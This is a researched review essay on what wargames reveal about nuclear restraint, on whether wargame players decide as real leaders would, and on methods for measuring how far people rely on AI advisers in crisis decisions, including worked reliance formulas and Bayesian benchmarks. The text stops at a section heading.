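Most of the evidence that players avoid nuclear weapons comes from historical records. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War wargames whose players included senior American officials. In a sample of 26 games from 1958 to 1972, players used nuclear weapons in only two. They generally held back even when the enemy had no nuclear weapons or when using their own would have brought a military advantage.

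Pauly used the records to work out why players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Players feared nuclear retaliation, thought conventional weapons would work better, or worried about their country's reputation. They rarely argued that using nuclear weapons would be immoral. Political and military elites were more reluctant than other players to use them.

The records let Pauly study officials whom few researchers could recruit today, but they can't be used to isolate a cause, because the games had different scenarios and nobody had assigned players at random to test a theory of restraint. Players' statements are also an imperfect guide to their motives. If moral objections sounded unprofessional in that group, players may have kept them to themselves.

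Emery (2021) makes this argument in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, which compares two games played in the 1950s at RAND, the research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND's mathematicians wanted a game that could test Cold War strategies scientifically. In their game, players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies, and fixed rules determined the results of their moves. For instance, a country hit by a first strike with a hydrogen bomb lost half its capital and 30 per cent of its population.

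The mathematicians' game repeatedly led to nuclear war. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs in their opening moves, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied both countries. The final round also ended in nuclear war.

RAND's social scientists thought this design absurd and built their own. Specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, with few limits on what they could propose. Referees assessed the moves, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines or the death of an important person. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took up most of the players' time for a month and included three senior diplomats. Nobody used nuclear weapons in any round. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology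 later adopted the design for its own games, which Pauly studied.

W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, recalled that players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in the classroom became cautious once they had to make the decisions. Emery concludes that the realistic game engaged players' emotions and moral intuitions, while the abstract one reduced mass death to a percentage.

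This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the games differed in their players, rules, length and purpose as well as their realism. Emery acknowledges that the mathematicians' players may have used nuclear weapons because they were not invested in the game or were testing its limits. RAND recorded the whole game in 1954, but no longer has a machine that can play the recordings.

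The contrast is also no evidence about computer advice, including whether it makes players more "rational" yet quicker to use nuclear weapons. The mathematicians' players used pegs and chips on a board, and RAND's computer-based games came later. Olaf Helmer, one of the mathematicians behind the design, did want each player to act as "something like an analogue computer", turning information into decisions without relying on personal judgement.

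### Is restraint a product of the game?

The amount of nuclear use varies enormously between games, which suggests that much of it depends on how people play and under what rules.

| Game | Players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL, control games | Individuals online, many from the general public | 73% of games |
| International Crisis Wargame, second scenario | Teams of professionals and students | 9% of teams |
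| US games, 1958–72, studied by Pauly | Officials, officers and civilian strategists | 2 of 26 games |
| RAND social scientists' game | Specialists and diplomats | 0 of 4 rounds |
| RAND mathematicians' game | Players bound by fixed rules | At least 2 rounds |

Some games gave players reasons to hold back that a real crisis would not. In the RAND social scientists' game, the Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their governments would, and referees could reject moves that seemed out of character. No government had used nuclear weapons since 1945, so players who held back were partly following instructions. Emery adds that players worried that escalation in the game might encourage it in the real world. Reddie and Goldblum point out that many traditional wargames also stop as soon as someone uses a nuclear weapon, so players who want to continue have a reason to wait.

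Other features of the games push players towards using nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that games give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". People who have set aside time to play may not want to spend it doing nothing. In SIGNAL, nuclear weapons cost about as much to use as other weapons. Its designers left players to set their own norms because a built-in penalty would have influenced the behaviour they wanted to study. Letchford and colleagues also saw some players ignore the game's goals and fire nuclear weapons at random.

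Players also avoid most of the political consequences that leaders would face. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but has not occurred in practice since 1945, and points to the political difficulties that scenarios leave out. On this view, SIGNAL's 73 per cent is better evidence of how people compete for points than of how national leaders would behave.

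The restraint in Pauly's games is closer to the historical record. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, observes that the historical answer to whether US leaders would use nuclear weapons is "an almost unqualified no". This makes the games more believable, but players and leaders could hold back for different reasons. Realism and senior players also do not guarantee restraint, since Proud Prophet, the 1983 Pentagon game, had both and ended in general nuclear war.

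These games are poor evidence of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. Comparisons between two versions of one game are more reliable, because anything that makes all the players cautious or reckless affects both versions. This makes the finding of weaker retaliation for drones more credible, as well as the International Crisis Wargame's result that only teams able to hack the enemy's nuclear command used nuclear weapons. However, no other experiment described here has tested whether overconfidence explains that result.

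Even when studies compare treatment and control groups, their results can depend on the setting. Tailored weapons had a large effect in a survey and almost none in SIGNAL, though both studies made this kind of comparison. If responses to AI advice also depend on the setting, an effect measured in a questionnaire could shrink or disappear in a game where players face the results of their decisions.

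## Do players decide as real leaders would?

A wargame's results are useful outside the game only if players behave roughly as leaders would. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames come closer to this than surveys do, and Tecott sets out their four reasons. Games immerse people more deeply. Expert players resemble real decision-makers more than typical survey respondents do. Players also argue with each other, as officials do, and face the consequences of their choices inside the game.

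Tecott replies that a game could be more lifelike than a survey and still be too unlike a real crisis to have much external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, settings and crises.

### Immersion without real stakes

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, try to explain why a game can feel real. Both were analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research institute. They argue that readers of a story briefly believe all of it before sorting fact from fiction. Readers can't change the events in a novel, which helps them remember that it is fiction. But players have to act on what they are told, which requires them to think in character. Perla and McGrady believe this makes players feel responsible for what happens next.

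Perla and McGrady have little evidence for this mechanism. In one experiment they describe, students read either a plain or a suspenseful account of how George Washington became president. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that Washington had been the first president. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the students were reading an account rather than playing a game.

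Stories can affect leaders. Perla and McGrady recount how Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about biological terrorism, alarmed President Bill Clinton more than official briefings had. The White House also held a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress for an extra $294 million for counterterrorism. This shows that fiction can change what a leader does afterwards, but not that people inside a fictional crisis choose as they would in a real one.

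The obvious difference between players and real leaders is the stakes. Tecott calls it a leap to assume that players think like policymakers who face the destruction of cities and the deaths of millions. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke: "Nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under". Perla and McGrady also accept that players may do things they would avoid in real life because "it's only a game".

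More immersion might not solve this. Tecott suggests that researchers try virtual reality, which could make a crisis more vivid but would still put nobody in danger. A Japanese review of wargaming as a research method, *国際政治学における分析手法としてのウォーゲームの活用* (Kurita [栗田], 2025), notes that players can also become too absorbed and pursue success under the game's rules in ways no real policymaker would. Kurita found no research that tests how immersed players need to be or how much each feature of a game contributes.

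Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, offers a better reason to trust some of what players do. In games about command and control, players sit in separate groups and pass information and orders over a network. Their command and control is "actual—not simulated", even though the war is imaginary. The same applies when players read a briefing, argue about a plan or weigh a recommendation from an AI adviser. On this reasoning, a game should be more lifelike when behaviour depends on how people handle information than when it depends on fear.

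### Do experts play differently?

Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested whether elites respond to experiments differently from the public. He collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on both groups. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared the effects of 162 treatments on the two groups and found significant differences in 39 cases, or 24 per cent. After he corrected for the false positives that arise from running many tests, only 19 differences remained significant, or about 12 per cent.

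This seems to support using ordinary players. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, noticed that most of the treatments had no clear effect on either elites or the public. When a treatment affects neither group, the two will appear to agree, but researchers learn little about how they would respond to a treatment that works.

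Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 unsuitable results, such as placebo tests, and combined similar results from the same study. They then looked separately at the treatments that had a significant effect on at least one group.

| Treatment effects compared | Number | Elites and public differed |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 12% |
| After removing and combining results | 90 | 23% |
| Treatment affected the public | 28 | 43% |
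| Treatment affected elites | 30 | 63% |

One of the studies asked about political violence. Members of the public thought voters would punish candidates who supported it, while elites thought that supporting it might, if anything, help a candidate.

The higher percentages probably overstate the gap. Elite samples are often small, so chance can make an effect look much larger than it is. Guntermann and Lenz selected the treatments that clearly affected elites, so they would also have selected some of these exaggerated effects, which would then differ from the public's. They consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. Still, their analysis means that we can't rely on Kertzer's 12 per cent to settle whether ordinary players are good substitutes for officials.

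The two groups were more alike when they received no treatment. Across the control groups, the average answers of elites and the public had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. Kertzer found something similar in surveys of foreign policy attitudes from 1975 to 2018, where the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year. Adjusting for demographic differences raised that range to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of what looks like expertise may come from the kinds of people who join the elite.

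However, the two groups' answers can be highly correlated and still differ. If elites were 15 percentage points less willing than the public to use force in every situation, the correlation would still be perfect. Guntermann and Lenz also cite an experiment by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) in which elites and non-elites made very different decisions about the same foreign situation.

The evidence from wargames is mixed too. Pauly found that elites in Cold War games were more reluctant than other players to use nuclear weapons, but Kurita reports that Reddie and Goldblum found expertise made little difference in SIGNAL. The games differed so much that each finding could be right for its own setting. Outside foreign policy, Bram found in five experiments that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Reddie (2024)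 still lists elite and non-elite play among the open questions about wargames.

Even expert players are rarely the people who would decide in a crisis. Kurita points out that traditional wargames have this problem too, because senior policymakers are hard to recruit even for one game. Organisers of those games usually recruit people with similar backgrounds instead. A retired colonel who plays a president may know far more about war than a student does, but still lacks experience of being president.

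### Groups and adversaries

Leaders usually make foreign policy decisions with other people, which is one reason to have players work in teams. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups avoid some of the mental habits that can make individuals too warlike. These habits include thinking less of an offer because a rival made it (reactive devaluation), assuming that a rival's harmful actions were deliberate, and taking risks when facing a loss.

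In three large experiments, groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Groups with a hierarchy did no better than groups of equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (Harvard Gazette, 2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea" for bad decisions.

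The finding weakens one argument for using wargames instead of surveys. If groups and individuals have the same biases, a survey of individuals can measure those biases just as well, at much lower cost. But the finding covers only certain biases, and discussion can still change a decision in other ways, as when a team in the International Crisis Wargame overruled its head of state.

In a real cabinet, a president can overrule advisers, and advisers may stay quiet to protect their careers. In *No Substitute for Experience*, Saunders (2017) studies how the balance of experience between leaders and their advisers affects decisions in war. Because roles in the International Crisis Wargame carried no powers, its teams could reproduce a cabinet's arguments but not its lines of authority. Kertzer and colleagues' result suggests that the missing hierarchy matters little for the biases they tested.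 It may matter more when a junior officer must decide whether to contradict a superior.

The enemy is harder to represent in a wargame. Perla and McGrady write that even expert red teams, the players who act as the enemy, are "slaves to their own worldviews". Kurita considers players from the rival country ideal, but they are hard to recruit when that country is hostile. Regional specialists can replace them but have their own biases.

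Designers can have similar blind spots about their own side. Perla and McGrady imagine a game about American strategy in the Iraq war. Its designers would probably include alliances, insurgents and the repair of public services. They would be much less likely to include anything like Abu Ghraib, the prison where American guards abused Iraqi detainees, even though the abuse affected how the Arab world saw the United States. Perla and McGrady call this kind of omission "the sanitary fantasy".

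### Consequences that someone has to invent

Players take a game more seriously when their choices have consequences, but umpires have to decide what those consequences are. Tecott notes that umpires who are short of time may guess how a battle would turn out, and suggests that they borrow from campaign analysis, which uses models to estimate the results of military operations. An analyst who doesn't know how accurate a missile is, for instance, can run the model with a high figure and a low one. Using these methods would make rulings more consistent, although players would still be responding to the model's assumptions.

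A mistake in one ruling can also affect everything that follows. Rubel gives the example of an umpire who looks up a battle's result in the wrong table, so players base their next decisions on a false result. Nobody can excuse this as the "fog of war". Designers can build uncertainty into a game on purpose, such as by showing players only what their reconnaissance could see. But an accidental error isn't designed to resemble real uncertainty, so researchers learn nothing from it about how people handle uncertainty.

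Dark Winter, a two-day game held in June 2001 about a smallpox attack on the United States, shows how much one wrong assumption can matter. The players included former governors and senior public health figures, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too many. At that rate, the epidemic became almost impossible to stop. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said the country was unprepared.

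Dark Winter had experienced players, strong emotions and serious consequences, all of which should increase ecological validity. The players may have behaved as real officials would if smallpox spread as fast as it did in the game. But their desperation is weak evidence of how officials would respond to the actual disease.

Some designers deliberately exaggerate a danger. Tecott observes that a designer who wants players to worry more about nuclear escalation may make very different choices from a researcher who wants to measure the risk. A teacher can reasonably let a border clash escalate to nuclear war to make officers more careful, but a researcher who later read the records might overestimate the danger of such clashes. Tecott therefore advises scholars who use archived games to find out how the organisers balanced teaching and research.

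### Is wargaming a craft or a science?

These problems are part of an older dispute. Kurita draws on RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels, who describes a division between people who treat wargaming as a science and people who treat it as an art. The first group thinks wargames should follow the same rules as other social science, including treatment and control groups. Most professional wargamers belong to the second group. They care more about realism and value games mainly for producing new ideas.

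Rubel's best argument for the craft approach comes from John Hanley, who ranked problems by how much is unknown about them. Engineers can solve a problem if they know all its parts. Someone hunting a submarine doesn't know where it is, but can use intelligence to calculate where it is likely to be. In war, people often don't know which factors matter. Rubel argues that such loosely defined problems need a flexible method, and that games can point to possibilities and likely causes without proving them.

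An experiment, by contrast, can only test something that researchers have already thought of. Rubel describes a game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster, having expected the help to arrive automatically. Another game showed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. It is hard to imagine researchers designing an experiment to discover either fact.

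The experimenters' best argument is that researchers can rarely tell why something happened in a rich, realistic game. Schechter and colleagues prioritize internal validity, which is how confident researchers can be that the treatment caused a difference between games. Researchers who can't identify the cause of a result in a game don't know what to look for in the real world.

Rubel's own criticisms of wargaming support this argument. Wargamers have no accepted standard for telling good games from bad ones, and few people want to criticise an expensive game. Rubel warns that games can therefore produce "valid-looking garbage".

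The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Rubel accepts that simple games, repeated many times, have produced valid statistical data about command and control. According to Kurita, Bartels thinks that people who use games to develop explanations can benefit from repetition but don't strictly need it. The experimenters have the better case on how much an AI adviser changes decisions, because that is a question about cause and effect. A craft game would be more useful beforehand, to find out what might go wrong between commanders and their advisers.

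Experimenters simplify their games to isolate a cause, and traditional wargamers simplify theirs because no game can include everything. Kurita concludes that neither group has systematic knowledge of how much it can leave out before players stop behaving realistically.

### Checking games against real events

Wargamers often cite history as evidence that games work. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping train the commanders who won the Second World War in the Pacific. They also mention a failure, a game the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 that did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year.

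These examples are about whether games prepare people, not whether players decide as real leaders would. The naval officers also had years of other training, and the emergency agency might have done even worse without its game.

A more direct test would give players a historical crisis, disguised so that they didn't recognise it, and compare their choices with what the leaders did. Nobody seems to have run such a test systematically. The results would be hard to interpret because each crisis has only one historical outcome. If 30 per cent of teams ordered a blockade, and the real president did too, the game might be accurate, or it might be far off because real presidents in that position would order one 90 per cent of the time. Researchers would need to repeat the test with many crises to find out whether choices that are common in games are also common in history.

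### Why an effect may transfer when the level does not

Experimenters don't need players to match leaders in every respect. Suppose a game makes everyone more willing to fire, because nobody really dies. Let L₁ be the share of real leaders who would fire with the treatment, and L₀ the share who would fire without it. If the game adds the same amount, b, to both shares, the measured effect is:

(L₁ + b) − (L₀ + b) = L₁ − L₀

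If a game raises the rate of firing by the same amount in the treatment and control groups, it overstates how often leaders fire but still gives the correct effect, because the two errors cancel. If it adds b₁ to the treatment group's rate and b₀ to the control group's, the measured effect is wrong by b₁ − b₀. The important question is therefore whether the game's artificial features change how people respond to the treatment.

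Wargames can understate a treatment's effect by removing the reason for it to work. SIGNAL's scoring may have done this for low-yield nuclear weapons, because it didn't reward players for sparing civilians. The drone wargame may also understate its effect. Its players only read about the deaths of four Americans, and a real commander would probably feel much angrier than they did about losing a crew, but no angrier about losing a drone.

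Whether an effect appears also depends on how much room the scenario leaves for behaviour to change. In the International Crisis Wargame, no team in any condition used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, so the cyber exploit could affect nuclear use only in the more dangerous second one. If the researchers had run only the first scenario, they might have concluded that the exploit didn't matter. This supports Tecott's concern that findings from one scenario may not apply to others.

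AI advice can have a different percentage-point effect on players and real leaders even if it multiplies their odds of acting by the same factor. In the invented warship game, 40 per cent of teams fired without an AI adviser and 70 per cent fired with one, a difference of 30 percentage points. The odds of firing rose from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5. Suppose real captains are more cautious, and only 5 per cent would fire without advice. If advice also multiplied their odds by 3.5, about 16 per cent would fire with it, an increase of 11 percentage points. A researcher who instead added the game's 30 points to the captains' 5 per cent would predict that 35 per cent would fire.

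Researchers can therefore more safely expect the direction of an effect to transfer than its size, but even the direction isn't guaranteed. In Guntermann and Lenz's control groups, elites and the public gave broadly similar answers, but they often differed in how they responded to treatments that had an effect. Researchers therefore can't assume that an effect will transfer just because they assigned the treatment at random. These results don't prove that average answers transfer better than effects, because a correlation between average answers and a test for different effects measure different things.

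Researchers can test this by repeating the comparison with different players and in different crises. Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers did some of this for the drone finding. A comparison that included both officials and ordinary players would be even more informative if it had enough officials to detect a difference between the groups.

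## How can reliance on AI advice be measured?

To measure reliance on an AI adviser, researchers have to find out what people would have decided without it. As the invented warship game showed, they can't learn this by counting how often people agree with the adviser.

Agreement with the AI's advice is still a common measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported the share of decisions that matched the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this share includes cases where the AI only confirmed what the person already thought. When a decision is wrong, they think it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led the person to it.

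### Before and after, or with and without

Most researchers measure reliance by asking the same person for a decision before and after they see the AI's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called the judge-advisor system. A person makes a first prediction, sees the AI's prediction, and then makes a final decision, rating their confidence both times. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of this design, which lets researchers see who changed their mind and in which direction.

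The alternative is to give advice to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, as in the warship game. Participants don't have to state a first judgement, so they decide more as they would in practice. But the comparison shows only the average effect. If the advice makes five captains fire who would have waited, and five others wait who would have fired, the share who fire stays the same and the advice appears to have had no influence.

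One problem with asking participants twice is that they sometimes change their minds simply because they get a second look. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so the study can't show how many would have switched without advice. A control group that reconsiders without advice would solve this.

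Stating a first judgement may also change the second. A commander who has announced a decision may be reluctant to reverse it, or may have thought harder about the case and become better at spotting bad advice. One experiment tested this by asking people to predict whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others had to make their own first. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. This is only mild reassurance, because two groups can be equally accurate and still rely on the AI to different degrees. The participants were also online volunteers with no colleagues watching, so they may have been less reluctant than a commander to change their minds.

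### How far an estimate moves

When people give a number, such as the probability of an attack, researchers can measure how far the advice moves them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. The AI adviser estimates 67 per cent, and the officer settles on 45 per cent. The weight of advice is (45 − 20) / (67 − 20) = 25/47, or about 0.53, so the officer moved just over half of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, a weight of 1 means adopting it completely, and a negative weight means moving away from it.

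The measure becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice is 67 per cent, an officer who starts at 65 and ends at 70 gets a weight of 2.5 after moving only five points. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore need a rule for such cases before they collect data.

Averages can also hide differences between officers that would matter in command of a warship. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the officers adopted it and half ignored it.

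### Good switches and bad ones

Unlike the weight of advice, appropriate reliance takes into account whether the advice was correct. It means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and designers can measure it if they know the correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues measure it using only cases where a person's first decision differed from the advice and one of the two was correct.

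| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = correct switches / all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = correct overrides / all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

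In a hypothetical game, 60 players disagree with their adviser about whether an aircraft is hostile. Forty are wrong at first, and 24 of them switch to the correct advice. The other 20 are right at first, and 12 of them resist the wrong advice. The rate of switching to correct advice and the rate of resisting wrong advice are both 0.60. In total, 32 of the 60 players switch, or 53 per cent, but that figure alone is little guide to how well they used the advice. If 16 of the 40 had switched to correct advice and 16 of the 20 to wrong advice, the overall switch rate would still be 53 per cent, but the other two rates would fall to 0.40 and 0.20.

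The two rates also need to be read together. Someone who switches 30 per cent of the time regardless of the advice will have a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.70. The two rates add up to 1 for anyone who switches blindly, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that people switch more when they should.

This affects how to read Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among those who received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance 71.9 per cent. The second figure means that people followed wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they followed correct advice, so they seem mainly to have been reluctant to change their answers. The researchers instead interpret it as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. When the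 AI also highlighted the words that led to its judgement, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9 per cent and relative self-reliance hardly changed. This is better evidence that people could tell correct advice from wrong advice, though the rise was only just statistically significant.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by about two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40 per cent without. The overall improvement is therefore not evidence that people got better at catching the AI's mistakes.

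Published error rates can be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Kahn and colleagues' cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials in one analysis, but in about 8 per cent in another that counted only trials with wrong advice. Small samples also make the rates uncertain. If 12 of 20 players resist wrong advice, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. This problem is especially serious in wargames because each team makes only a few decisions, whereas Schemmer and colleagues collected 16 from every participant.

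### How much reliance would be right?

With both rates at 0.60, the 60 players made 36 correct decisions (24 correct switches and 12 correct overrides). Their adviser was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, so they would have made 40 correct decisions by always following it. The group would have done better by relying on the AI more, even though eight players accepted wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance.

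Guo and colleagues argue that this kind of contradiction comes from judging each decision in hindsight. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. People over-rely if they follow the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it in a smaller share.

Their method also separates errors caused by following the adviser too often or too rarely from errors caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the evidence in the game was clear enough for a rational player to get all 60 cases right by switching to the adviser's recommendation 40 times. The real players switched only 32 times. If they had chosen those 32 cases perfectly, they would have made 52 correct decisions, so they lost eight by switching too rarely. They lost another 16 by switching in the wrong cases, leaving 36 correct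 decisions.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment with questions from an American law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but calculated that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Telling such people to trust the AI less would therefore hardly help, and they would instead need better clues about when it is likely to fail.

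### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the rational response to evidence by combining the prior probability (how likely something was beforehand) with how reliably the evidence distinguishes true cases from false ones.

Suppose that attacks occur in 1 per cent of alarming situations. An AI adviser detects 90 per cent of real attacks, and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the situations without one. After a warning, the probability of an attack is:

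(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

Out of 1,000 such situations, ten involve attacks, and the adviser detects nine of them. It also gives false alarms in 99 of the other 990. Only nine of its 108 warnings are real, so a warning raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to only about 8 per cent.

A commander who puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent after hearing the warning has therefore responded too strongly, and one who puts it at 3 per cent too weakly. This benchmark works only if the players know the prior and the adviser's error rates, and if the game matches what they were told. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86 per cent accurate in general, but they chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time so that they could observe enough responses to bad advice. Participants did not know its accuracy, and some reluctance to switch to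 the advice of an AI that is wrong half the time is reasonable.

Beliefs and actions also need separate benchmarks. Let F be the harm from acting on a false alarm and M the harm from failing to act on a real attack. Acting is better when the probability of attack exceeds F / (F + M). If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the commander should hold fire at an 8 per cent probability. If missing an attack would be 20 times worse, the threshold drops to about 5 per cent, and the commander should act. An observer who sees only the decision to fire can't tell whether the commander misjudged the warning or feared a missed attack more than the observer does. Asking players for a probability as well as an action helps separate these explanations.

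The benchmark also shows why no single weight of advice is correct. Take the officer who moved from 20 to 45 per cent after the AI said 67. If hostile and harmless aircraft are equally common, and the officer and the AI have independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 34 per cent, so the officer moved too far. But if the 20 per cent was just the known share of hostile aircraft, and the officer had no other evidence, the right answer is the AI's 67 per cent, so the officer moved too little. Commanders and their AI advisers may often look at the same radar track, in which case the advice contains less new information than it seems to and a small response can be rational.

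### Too little faith in the AI, or too much in oneself?

A person who gives advice too little weight may distrust the adviser or may be too sure of their own information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) presents a way to tell these apart. The researchers paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with bonuses for accuracy. Each person saw an estimate of the probability that a statement was true, from an AI fact-checker built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated the fact-checker, so that about 80 per cent of the statements it rated 80 per cent likely to be true were true.

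In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and got 73.5 per cent right, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have got by following the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so their own knowledge and searches were useful. But when it gave a probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had copied it. A rational person would do at least as well as the AI on average, because they could always copy it, so the participants were under-responding to its advice.

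To find out why, the researchers used a second stage in which participants judged some statements with the AI's assessment and others knowing only the overall share of true statements. The judgements without the AI showed how much people's own information was worth. The researchers could then estimate how people combined it with the AI's. A simplified version of their model uses the odds that a statement is true:

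final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (odds from own information)^c

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, b and c both equal 1 for a rational person. A b below 1 means the person neglects the AI, and a c above 1 means the person is overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.8 and c at 1.6.

For example, suppose the AI gives a statement an 85 per cent chance of being true, while a person's own evidence points to 25 per cent. Bayes' rule gives 65 per cent, so the person should answer "true". With the estimated weights, the person arrives at 41 per cent and answers "false". Correcting only the neglect of the AI raises the 41 per cent to 49, so the answer is still "false". Correcting only the overconfidence raises it to 57, so the answer becomes "true".

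The full results follow the same pattern. The researchers calculated that removing overconfidence would improve accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and removing neglect of the AI would improve it by only 0.1. Participants' own ratings also suggest overconfidence, since 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true.

Military officers might not behave the same way. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study of professional radiologists that found the opposite. In that study, b was 0.26 and c was 0.87, so the radiologists judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to help. They did not plan their analysis of causes in advance, and it assumes that all participants combine information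 in the same way. Still, the method would be valuable in a wargame because distrust of the AI and overconfidence need different remedies. Showing officers the adviser's test record might reduce their distrust, but an overconfident officer needs feedback on their own mistakes.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these benchmarks require a correct answer, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. But experts may disagree about whether a president should strike or wait in a crisis, and nobody can replay the crisis to find out who was right. Researchers can still measure how much an adviser influences such choices by randomly assigning its recommendations.

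Suppose 60 teams face the same crisis, and the AI advises 30 of them, chosen at random, to strike and the other 30 to wait. If 18 of the teams advised to strike do so (60 per cent), and nine of those advised to wait strike anyway (30 per cent), then advice to strike rather than wait raised the strike rate by 30 percentage points. Random assignment also provides a baseline for agreement, because about half the teams would agree with the advice by chance if it had no effect, however aggressive or cautious they were. Here 39 of the 60 agreed, or 65 per cent.

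A third group of teams that received no advice would show which recommendation has more influence. If 40 per cent of those teams strike, advice to strike raised the rate by 20 percentage points and advice to wait lowered it by ten. An adviser that has more influence when it recommends striking than when it recommends waiting would be a serious concern, even if its overall influence were modest.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, used a similar method for financial advice. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. They chose shares with reasonable arguments for and against each, and participants' initial rankings included all six possible orders. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of the participant's preference, and balanced the six orders across the groups.

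They also varied whether the AI adapted its arguments to the participant's background and values. With this tailoring, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35 to 59 per cent, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. The AI's recommendation and evidence stayed the same, so these increases came from how it framed its arguments.

In a wargame, too, both recommendations must be believable, and the AI should argue for them equally well, at similar length and with similar confidence. Otherwise the researchers may measure the quality of one argument instead of people's readiness to follow the adviser. The method also measures only influence, so a 30-point shift could mean that the AI drew attention to good reasons or that tired players took the easy option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI advice can sway people's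 moral judgements even when it is inconsistent, and that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

### Time, checking and stated trust

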